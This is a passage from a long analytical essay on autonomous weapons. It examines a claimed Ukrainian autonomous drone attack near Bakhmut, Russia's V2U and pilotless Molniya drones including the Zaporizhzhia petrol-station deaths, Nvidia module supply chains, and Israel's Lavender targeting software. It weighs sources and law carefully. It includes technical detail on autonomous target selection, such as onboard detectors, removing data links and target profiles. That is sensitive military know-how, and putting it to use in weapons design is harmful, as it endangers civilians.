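Only the later reconnaissance links the drones to the deaths. A camera overhead can show bodies and a damaged truck, but it is much harder to tell from the air what killed the men. The front was under constant shelling and drone attack, so some of them may have died before the quadcopters arrived. The reconnaissance also could not show what the soldiers were doing when they died. Ten drones produced perhaps three hits. In the published quotations, Kokhanovskyy did not account for the rest, which may have crashed, found nothing or struck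 targets that another drone had already hit.

There are still reasons to take him seriously. He described something that Ukraine's rules prohibit, and it would be awkward for a Ukrainian supplier to invent that at an embassy event. The technical step was also small by then. dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles, though not infantry, without human help. But he makes drones for a living and blames the existing restrictions for the project's lack of progress, so he benefits if people believe that the technology works and that only the rules prevent its use.

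### How the two accounts compare

| | Libya, 2020 | Ukraine, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the account | UN experts investigating an arms embargo | A drone maker who was not present |
| Weapon | Kargu-2, a known product | Ten quadcopters, maker unclear |
| Place of the attack | Not given | Near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar |
| Attack without an operator | Stated as something the weapon was programmed to do | Stated as something that happened |
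| Deaths | None tied to the weapon | "A couple of soldiers", seen afterwards |
| Public video or flight record | None | None |
| Response | The maker said an operator must order the attack | Kyiv has not confirmed it |

The Libyan account comes from the more careful source, but that source never described a particular attack. Kokhanovskyy did, though from hearsay. His account is the better evidence on whether a drone has attacked soldiers no person had picked out, because it is at least a definite claim from someone close to the people involved. It would still need a flight log, a video or a second witness to be treated as established. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by Gerald Mako, calls the attack Kokhanovskyy described the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people, if confirmed. The Panel's report on Libya was public five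 years earlier, so Mako's claim holds only if that report is read as narrowly as its wording requires.

Mako also explains why better evidence may never appear. Video sent back by the drone and the operator's log would usually show whether an attack was autonomous. An autonomous drone without a data link provides neither, and the explosion destroys whatever it stored on board.

### Attacking whatever is in an area

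By Kokhanovskyy's account, anything his drones found in the chosen area was a target, so the software only had to detect a person or a vehicle, not tell a soldier from a civilian. Somebody had judged before the drones took off that everyone in that area was an enemy.

Armies have long attacked ground in this way, as when gunners shell a trench line without identifying each man in it. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks that treat several separate military objectives in a town or village as one. An attack on a short stretch of defended trench could satisfy both rules if recent reconnaissance showed that no civilians remained there. Ten small charges might do less damage to the surroundings than an artillery barrage.

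The arrangement works only if the judgement about the area is right. Suppose 50 people are in it, 48 soldiers and two villagers who never left, and each of ten drones hits a different person at random. The chance that at least one villager is hit is 36%, although villagers are only 4% of the people there. A better detector would not help, because it would find the villagers more reliably too. Ukrainian officials said several hundred residents were still in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024. Nobody has published the test's exact location, so how close they were to it is unknown.

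An attacker can reduce the risk to civilians with reconnaissance, a small area and a short time limit. Surrender is a harder problem, because reconnaissance can't rule out that someone will surrender later. In May 2023, also near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The Wall Street Journal reported that its crew dropped him a note and led him to Ukrainian lines. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters had no crew watching, and would not have distinguished a man with his hands up from anyone else in the area.

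The wounded raise the same difficulty, and using ten drones makes it worse. The first explosion will probably leave injured soldiers, whom the law protects if they can no longer fight, while other drones are still searching. The ICRC holds that users must be sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, and it is hard to see how such an attack could meet that standard unless the drones sought only vehicles or equipment. Defenders of the weapon can fairly reply that soldiers cannot surrender to an artillery shell either, and the law does not ban artillery. But the Protocol also forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors, and a weapon sent to find and kill everyone in an area comes closer to that than a shell, which does not search for survivors.

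Mako worries that no one will be clearly accountable when a machine picks the target, and lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as candidates. Responsibility seems clearer in an area attack, because whoever chose the area and released the drones made the decision that mattered. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a legal booklet for Ukrainian forces, places responsibility on operators who carry out unlawful attacks and on commanders who order or approve them. The difficult part is proving what they knew about the area at the time.

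### Ukraine's rule that a human decides

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and it has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. Accounts of the rule differ. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a defence ministry ban on fully autonomous operation and a requirement that humans verify targets in the final stage. dev.ua and Tom's Hardware describe a ban that applies to attacks on people. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits any AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because Ukrainian forces use terminal guidance, which is AI in the final stage, in thousands of drones.

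The ban on attacking people without human verification fits Ukrainian practice best. It would allow software to finish an attack on a tank, and perhaps to find the tank. It also fits the interceptor that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, presented in June 2026, as InternetUA reported. An operator selects an incoming uncrewed Russian attack drone on a screen and clicks once, and the system completes the interception.

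It is unclear how firm the rule is. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### The tests in Crimea

Fedorov ran Ukraine's defence ministry from January 2026 until President Zelensky dismissed him in July. In an interview at the end of that month, he said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone was not yet in mass production. A year earlier, he had thought that fully autonomous drones might still be years away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*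 (2025).

This is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account in one respect, because a minister would normally know what his forces were testing, but it is less detailed. Kramer's article doesn't give dates, the number of strikes, their results or what the drones hit. It also doesn't explain how the tests fit with the ministry's rule. The tests may have been exempt, or the drones may have looked only for equipment, in which case a ban limited to people would not have applied.

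The second possibility has some support. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) reported that Fedorov's aides had described the technology in the spring as focused, for now, mostly on identifying military equipment rather than soldiers. This focus matters more in Crimea than it did near Bakhmut, because around two million people live on the peninsula and military vehicles share its roads with civilian ones. Nobody could reasonably treat everything in a large area there as a target, so the software has to tell military objects from civilian ones by itself. It can make all the errors described in the invented road example, with no one to catch them. In July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian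 AI-controlled drone* (2026).

### The case for letting the drone choose, and the case against

Fedorov's main argument is about saving Ukrainian lives. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and he wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible. Drone pilots are also in danger, because Russia has set up a unit called Rubicon to find and attack them. That danger is a good reason to move pilots away from the front, but it doesn't by itself justify letting a drone pick its targets. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that the goal was for an operator to control a battlefield drone from any city in the country. That would protect the pilot, and a person would still be watching the target.

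In a June 2026 interview, summarised in dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026), Fedorov argued that drones need to select targets autonomously only where the link to the operator will not hold. He said Russia had not yet found an answer to Ukraine's medium-range strikes, but he expected it to, and Ukraine would then need cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them on their own. This is probably his strongest argument, and it follows directly from the jamming that drove the spread of terminal guidance.

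He has also called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said they will protect the countries that have them. The comparison is weak. Few states have nuclear weapons, partly because they are very hard to make, whereas Fedorov wants drones to be cheap and disposable. If Ukraine can make them, Russia can too, and Mako warns that each side would then feel pressure to automate its defences, leaving less time to stop an escalation.

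Some people doubt that removing the human loses much. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He thinks a state fighting for its existence will use whatever means it has. The deference he describes is what Blanchard and Bruun call automation bias, but it is a stronger argument against poorly designed approval steps than against human approval itself, because a tired operator who approves nearly everything may still notice a white flag.

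The objections come from soldiers as well as humanitarian organisations. Kramer found Ukrainian commanders who thought a quick move to uncrewed battle had little to do with conditions in the trenches. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that keeping humans in the loop must have worked better, since Ukraine did not repeat the 2024 test on a larger scale. Kokhanovskyy says the rules prevented that, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the test's results. Another academic called the attack a theft of human dignity, an objection that would apply even if the drones never made a mistake.

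Fedorov's answer to critics is that "the risks are not as high as you think". Ukraine has unusually good material for training such systems, a library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos that it has opened to companies from allied countries. Some of the footage shows people running and hiding as an attack drone approaches. Civilians do this too, so a system that learned to associate those movements with soldiers could mistake a civilian for one, although there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a weapon this way.

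Fedorov also has a growing stake in the answer. He told Kramer in July that he might join a company developing the weapon tested in Crimea. In September he launched the "Army of Robots", an initiative for investment, research and production that aims to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). He may still be right about the risks, but his stake is a reason to want measurements.

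Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground. This was literally true near Bakhmut and in Crimea. Errors are hard to measure on a battlefield, even for an army that wants to know them. The army can count bodies and burnt trucks through reconnaissance afterwards, but it can't count the people the drone wrongly took for targets unless someone on the ground identifies the dead.

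## Russian drones without a radio link, and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

Some of Russia's newest attack drones come down without exploding, and Ukrainian engineers take them apart. Outsiders had no such wreckage to study for the Libyan and Ukrainian accounts. The evidence about autonomy comes from the V2U, a small winged loitering munition, and from a version of the cheap Molniya that has a camera and a computer but no antenna. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya without an antenna killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine.

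### What the V2U carried, and what it stopped carrying

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, first spotted the V2U in September 2024 at a "Tanker Day" event in the Russian city of Kazan, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Russia is first known to have used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. It has a wingspan of 1.2 m and cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. In mid-May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert with the call sign Flash who has inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

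The HUR published its findings that June and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. But Interfax-Ukraine, reporting the same findings, also describes a modem with a Ukrainian provider's SIM card, which let a pilot fly the drone by video over Ukraine's mobile phone network. A person could therefore have picked the target in any given V2U strike that spring.

CSIS found that the V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

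The V2U's computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics and computer vision. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a general-purpose object detector that anyone can download. CSIS says the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion, not by semantic classification. That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which assigns each object it detects a class from a fixed list and processes one frame at a time. The drone may combine the detector with a simpler tracker like the ordinary Molniya's, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. Nobody has published the V2U's list of classes, which would show what it looks for.

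### What a missing modem shows

A drone with neither a modem nor a fibre-optic cable cannot receive commands or send back pictures, so nobody can choose or approve its target after launch. If the drone had used a cable, the spool would turn up in the wreckage. Either people set the point of impact before launch, as they do when they give a missile coordinates, or software chose it in flight.

The missing modem rules out a pilot but doesn't show which of these happened. Neither does the camera, because a drone can use one just to navigate. The HUR thinks the V2U navigates by matching the ground to stored pictures, as Ukraine's longer-range drones do.

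The V2U's computer, a Jetson Orin, suggests that the drone does more than navigate, although engineers sometimes fit a stronger part than they need. The Ukrainian investigative group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN (2026) say in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") that a hobby computer the size of a credit card is enough for navigation by camera. Hardware of similar power can hold a lock on a target that an operator has picked. A Jetson Orin costs more and can detect and classify possible targets.

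The missing modem, the capable computer and the reported detector together make autonomous target selection the most likely explanation for the autumn drones. CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat is about right. There is little evidence of how well the drone chooses targets. Russian engineers had other reasons to drop the modem, which relied on a phone network under Ukrainian control and could be jammed. Its removal shows that somebody thought the V2U worth launching without a pilot, but not that they thought it reliable.

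The lack of a radio link may also have made the drone harder to improve. Beskrestnov described the flights of spring 2025 as a way of training the drone's software, and Long War Journal expected the software to get better as its developers gathered more real-world data. But a drone that has no modem and explodes on its target sends no data back. CSIS mentions a reconnaissance version that carries extra batteries in place of the warhead and lands by parachute. That version could supply new pictures, though no public evidence shows that Russia uses it this way.

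### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The best-known case of V2Us apparently choosing their own targets is an attack in May 2025 on Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that a "swarm of seven" had apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a branch of Nova Poshta, a parcel company, and people at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle and then dived. In CSIS's account, the group left a planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones selected targets autonomously and made decisions as a group.

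| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some V2Us have wings painted in different colours | Photographs of recovered drones | Observed |
| Seven drones attacked near a parcel office and a market | Beskrestnov's account | Reported by one expert |
| They circled before they dived | Beskrestnov's account | Reported by one expert |
| They abandoned a planned route | Neither source explains how anyone knew the route | Inferred |
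| Software picked the vehicles and people | The drones' behaviour | Inferred |
| The wing colours let the drones keep formation | The paint and the formation | Inferred, as CSIS itself says |

The date of the incident weakens CSIS's reading. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems, so the seven drones in May very probably had them too, and one or more pilots could have seen the vehicles on video and steered towards them. Neither source describes such striking behaviour by the autumn drones, whose hardware leaves almost no room for human control.

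The purpose of the paint is also unclear. CSIS suggests that each drone's camera recognises the others by their markings, which would let six or seven fly together without a radio signal. Long War Journal notes that the drones could presumably communicate through their modems or over Wi-Fi. The colours might equally help a launch crew or a pilot tell the drones apart. Recovered software that included a class for coloured wings would be good evidence for CSIS's idea, but nobody has reported finding any.

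The evidence is also subject to selection bias. If Russia was launching around a thousand V2Us a month, most flights went unreported or looked unremarkable, so analysts can judge the software's behavior only from the flight that somebody found striking.

Assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones found them without an operator, Long War Journal offers two explanations. The software may not yet be able to tell some military and civilian targets apart, or its makers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides drive them. The two would look the same from the ground but differ greatly in law, because the first is a recognition error that better training of the software might reduce and the second is a deliberate target profile. A profile that included every parked car would make strikes on civilians routine however well the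 detector worked. It would not explain an attack on people at a market, unless it also covered people.

### The same idea on a cheaper drone

In 2026 Russia put similar equipment on the Molniya. The ordinary version holds a lock on an object after a pilot has marked it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes the new one as using only a camera and an onboard computer to navigate, search for a target and carry out the final attack. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

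Beskrestnov, who by then was advising Ukraine's defence minister, announced around the end of June that a Molniya had attacked without a pilot. The first confirmed shoot-down of such a drone followed about a week later, over Zaporizhzhia. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, the main user is Russia's 50th "Varyag" drone brigade, working alongside Rubicon, a unit that also hunts Ukrainian drone pilots.

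The change of aircraft matters because Russia launches thousands of Molniyas, including up to ten a day towards Zaporizhzhia. In an interview that Gwara Media (2026) summarised in September, Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine by putting AI on its cheapest drone along the entire front. He said that Ukraine started using AI to search for targets before Russia did and has prototypes of its own, but that Russia scaled the technology up very fast. No public figure gives the share of Molniyas that fly without an operator, so "entire front" may describe where they have appeared more than how many there are.

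### 6 July 2026

Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. A small drone flew into Zaporizhzhia towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

*NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news site Meduza's summary of the investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. This is the first piece of evidence that they were autonomous. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Air-defence commanders found Nvidia modules in the wreckage and began to suspect that software was choosing the targets.

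The most important evidence was inside the module, whose contents were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say they found images of the terrain for navigation and examined code that showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If so, the investigators could read the drone's target profile directly. Outsiders have had to guess the profiles of the V2U and the quadcopters near Bakhmut from what those drones hit.

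It is less clear which drone the module came from. Kramer and Meduza connect the unencrypted chip with the attack. But Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report on the same investigation, says that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. The drone that killed three people did explode. Ukrainian officials showed Kramer's team two wrecks with modules inside, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed. Investigators most likely read the software of similar drones and attributed it to this one, which flew in the same way, in the same city and with the same lack of radio traffic. That attribution is reasonable, but it is still an inference from similar aircraft.

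### Who chose the petrol station, and who chose the tank

According to the experts and officials Kramer interviewed, people programmed the drone to fly to one petrol station, and once it was close, the drone selected the object to hit, most likely propane tanks. People therefore found the site and decided to attack it, while the drone did the final search, identified an object, tracked it and struck it. This is autonomous target selection, but within very narrow limits. In the Ukrainian test, according to Kokhanovskyy, the drones attacked anything they saw in an area, whereas this drone was limited to one site and, it seems, a short list of objects.

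Older cruise missiles came close to this. Since the 1980s the American Tomahawk has compared its camera's view with stored pictures of specific places. The Molniya instead looks for a kind of object, and would presumably recognise a propane tank anywhere. If its navigation drifted by a street or two, it could attack the wrong station while working as its makers intended.

Beskrestnov has described a looser arrangement, in which the operator chooses a direction and a type of target but not the specific building. Gwara Media quotes him as saying that an operator can give such a drone a picture of what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees.

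### Where distinction failed

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kushnikov's description fits the deaths better, because no published account suggests that the software took the three victims for soldiers or aimed at people.

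The failure of distinction came before the launch, when somebody chose a petrol station as the target. Under Additional Protocol I, a petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A station that fuelled army trucks might meet that test, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that this one did. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres. They did not know why Russia had picked these targets for its tests. It may be because a detector can find a large, stationary fuel tank much more easily than a soldier in a trench.

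The software may have worked as intended up to the last moment. If it had identified a propane tank and was steering towards it, its recognition was correct but the tank was not a lawful target, so better recognition would not have protected anyone. A drone that got past the wall and hit the tank might well have killed more people, since propane burns.

The three apparently died because of a flight failure. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, and Tu.no says that it crashed into a wall and that its debris killed them. A human pilot can also hit a wall, particularly once buildings have begun to block the video signal. These deaths therefore should not be counted as a recognition error, and they are not evidence of how often the software confuses one thing with another.

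The lack of a pilot may still have mattered. Kramer writes that Bubynets ran for her life. A pilot with a live picture might have noticed her running and turned away, which this drone could not do. But a pilot ordered to bomb a petrol station might have continued anyway.

Kramer also reports an argument that weapons should in future be required to carry AI because, unlike a shell or an unguided bomb, they could then check what they are about to hit. A weapon built to hold back when it detected civilians could be safer than a shell. But by the Ukrainian account, this drone's code listed things to attack, and nobody has reported a class for things to avoid, such as a crowd or an ambulance.

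The recovered code makes responsibility easier to establish. A list of target types that includes propane tanks is some evidence of the intentions of the people who wrote it. The explosion usually destroys such evidence, as Mako warned, but in Zaporizhzhia some drones failed to explode. Such finds may become rarer. Beskrestnov said the Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had an extra circuit meant to destroy the drone if anyone opened it.

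### How much rests on Ukrainian sources

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in showing that Russia is going beyond acceptable limits. Outsiders have checked only part of it. Kramer's team saw and photographed two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were Jetson Orins. No independent laboratory has published an examination of the code, so the evidence for the target list is the account of the officials who read the code.

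The sources are also fewer than they seem. Beskrestnov supplied the account of the May 2025 attack, the idea that wing colours hold the formation together, the first report of an antenna-less Molniya and most of the later warnings. Kateryna Bondar wrote the CSIS study and is also the outside expert in Kramer's article, where she calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The target code would be better proof if others could examine it, because some operator-controlled drones also carry the module.

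Neither the Kremlin nor Russia's defence ministry appears to have responded publicly. Russian media reported on the pilotless Molniya on 1 July, five days before the deaths. Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reports that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site without a pilot. Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) describes the target as a site of the Ukrainian armed forces and presents the attack as progress by Russian industry. Both outlets were relaying Beskrestnov, so their reports are not separate evidence that the capability exists. They do show that Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, was happy to advertise it.

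Claims about what happened for the first time in Zaporizhzhia also vary. The one the evidence supports is Bondar's narrow claim that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls these the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, which is too broad, because landmines have killed people that way for decades. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) suggests that this may be the first time Russia deployed a drone able to target and detonate entirely on its own, but if CSIS is right about the V2U, that happened at least eight months earlier.

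### American chips, by way of China

Ukraine has found the Jetson Orin in several quite different Russian weapons.

| Weapon | Ukraine's find reported | Link to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| V2U | June 2025 | Mobile-network modem, gone by that autumn |
| Shahed-136 long-range attack drone | June 2025 | Radio modem, control from up to 150 km |
| Molniya, AI version | Summer 2026 | None |
| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile | August 2026 | Not stated |

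UNITED24 Media reported on a Shahed that had a camera and the same Nvidia module, but Russian operators could steer it by hand. The module alone is therefore little proof that a drone targets autonomously.

Nvidia told Kramer that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The company does not sell the module in Russia but says that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, Nvidia also says it cannot track each device after the sale. The module costs a few hundred dollars. Markings on the one in the S-71M missile date its manufacture to March 2025, well after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. It went from the factory into a Russian missile and then into Ukrainian hands in at most 17 months.

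CSIS examined 705 components that make AI functions possible in Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. China supplied less than 9% of all the components. Militarnyi says that most of the V2U's parts are Chinese, but its count includes the motor and batteries, which CSIS leaves out because they have nothing to do with AI. According to Ukrainian authorities cited by The Insider, about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, whoever made them.

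Export controls restrict a part Russia needs, but so far they have not stopped Russia from getting it. The part is far harder to control than a missile engine because robotics students can order it. The software is even harder to control because a free detector has no supply chain to interrupt.

### Longer ranges by the end of 2026

The day after the Zaporizhzhia deaths, Beskrestnov told NV that full automation of Shahed drones was only a matter of time (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026). Shaheds fly hundreds of kilometres into Ukraine, so this would extend autonomous target selection from cities near the front to the whole country. The reason he gave in September was that jamming will sooner or later cover all of Russia as well as Ukraine, so long-range drones on both sides will have to navigate without satellites. He also said that AI-guided V2U drones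 had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. If so, Russia was attacking the same kind of target with two different drones.

The Zaporizhzhia deaths still appear to be the only ones caused by an autonomous Russian drone that have a published forensic account. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from Ukraine's own tests in Crimea.

The Molfar study, published in late November, reports that Russia has fitted the same camera-navigation module to the Molniya and to its newer jet-powered long-range drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. The equivalent unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg. Molfar also identifies a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who was discussing drone cameras and navigation without satellites in 2022 and later appears on patents for recognising military equipment automatically. None of this shows that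 a Geran has chosen its own target, though Molfar says Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles able to do so.

According to Molfar, Russia's main incentive for autonomy is the ability to hit moving targets. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, an operator cannot steer a drone deep behind the front, so long-range weapons can only hit targets whose coordinates are known in advance. A drone that searches an area by itself could attack a moving train or a column of trucks. Molfar considers the remaining step to full autonomy a matter of choice, since the hardware and software already exist.

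That step would make recognition matter far more than it did in Zaporizhzhia. A petrol station does not move, so a person can check beforehand what it is. On a road, a drone would have to tell target trucks from other trucks at the moment of attack, as in the invented road example, with nobody watching.

Molfar argues that even if the algorithms were wrong 25% of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it. The 25% is an illustration, not a measurement, and Molfar does not say which kind of error it means. If an error only wastes a drone, the argument holds for the attacker. But an error can also mean a strike on a bus, and then more drones mean more wrong strikes. If a quarter of drones hit the wrong target, a hundred would produce 25 wrong strikes and a thousand would produce 250.

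## Software that listed people to attack in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel's army reportedly used software to list individual people to attack, whereas the code in the Russian drones reportedly named kinds of object, such as propane tanks. Officers approved the people the software proposed and pilots dropped the bombs, so the software was a decision-support system and the weapons were not autonomous. This is the best-documented case of a state targeting people by identity, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from soldiers speaking anonymously.

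The war began after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. The main source on the software is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked first-hand with AI that generated targets for assassination.

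### How Lavender scored people

In earlier wars the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. An officer had to check the evidence of each target's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. This was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target. One officer said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

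The army used Lavender to find them. According to the officers, its makers gave it information on known members of Hamas and of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which features those people had in common and looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.

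Nobody has published the features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar machine, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone or address. The book does not name Lavender, so these may not be its features. If they are, changes of phone and address would have been much less useful during the war, because hundreds of thousands of people were fleeing their homes and, according to one source, Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

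In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discuss their legal and technical study of Lavender. Rehak, a computer scientist, says it uses positive-unlabelled learning. The program receives data on some confirmed militants and a large unlabelled population, then ranks the population by resemblance to the militants. No one in such data is a confirmed civilian, so people have to check separately how many civilians score highly. Rehak relies on press investigations for his knowledge of the data, so his description is an expert reading of those reports, not independent evidence.

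A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the examples of "militants" in the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He objected that this would lead the program to pick out other civilians who communicated in similar ways. Sources said it wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives. They said it also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

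### What the reported figures measure

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B., said this was the peak and that the number "changed all the time" because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. A later legal analysis, the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, cites the same investigation for "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks, which treats B.'s peak as a minimum.

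B. also explained why the threshold changed. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted at officers for more. The commander in the invented road example faces the same pressure, but here the threshold was applied to people. When the army used a broader definition, the list filled with civil defence workers and police officers.

It is not known how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, and the officers' accounts of the timing conflict. The investigation says the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One source said everyone on them went into the tracking software a few weeks later. But another officer, E., said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. He may have been describing a different unit or misremembering the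 dates. If he was right, most of the people on the lists were never attacked as a result.

Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use. The 10% error rate is the share of listed people who were wrongly listed, like the last column in the table of thresholds for the invented road. It does not give the chance that a given civilian in Gaza ended up on the list. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong.

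The true number may well have been higher. The sample was large enough for a fair estimate, since 300 names would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. But the check applied to the threshold in use at the time, and lowering the threshold normally lets in more errors. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers, so an affiliated person was not necessarily a fighter. A checker who accepted the loose definition in the training data would have marked a civil defence worker as a correct result.

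The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, who said he spent that long on each target and handled dozens a day. Fifty checks at that pace would take about 17 minutes. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources support his broader account, saying that officers didn't have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had picked someone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried reviews probably result from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

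B. explained that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can also lead people to choose wrong targets, and nobody has published the error rate of human analysts for comparison. But consistency is only an advantage if the number of attacks stays the same. An analyst who is wrong in 20% of 50 cases produces ten wrong names, while a program that is wrong in 10% of 37,000 cases produces 3,700.

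### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Its fullest answer is a statement last updated in October 2026, which describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza (IDF, 2024). The IDF says that Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack, and that being in the database is never enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each attack rather than for a whole category. The IDF also says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

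In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied having any AI that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said most of its munitions were precision-guided. It said Hamas systematically operates from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and uses civilians as human shields. The six officers agreed with part of this, telling +972 Magazine that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and schools and that militants travelled in ambulances.

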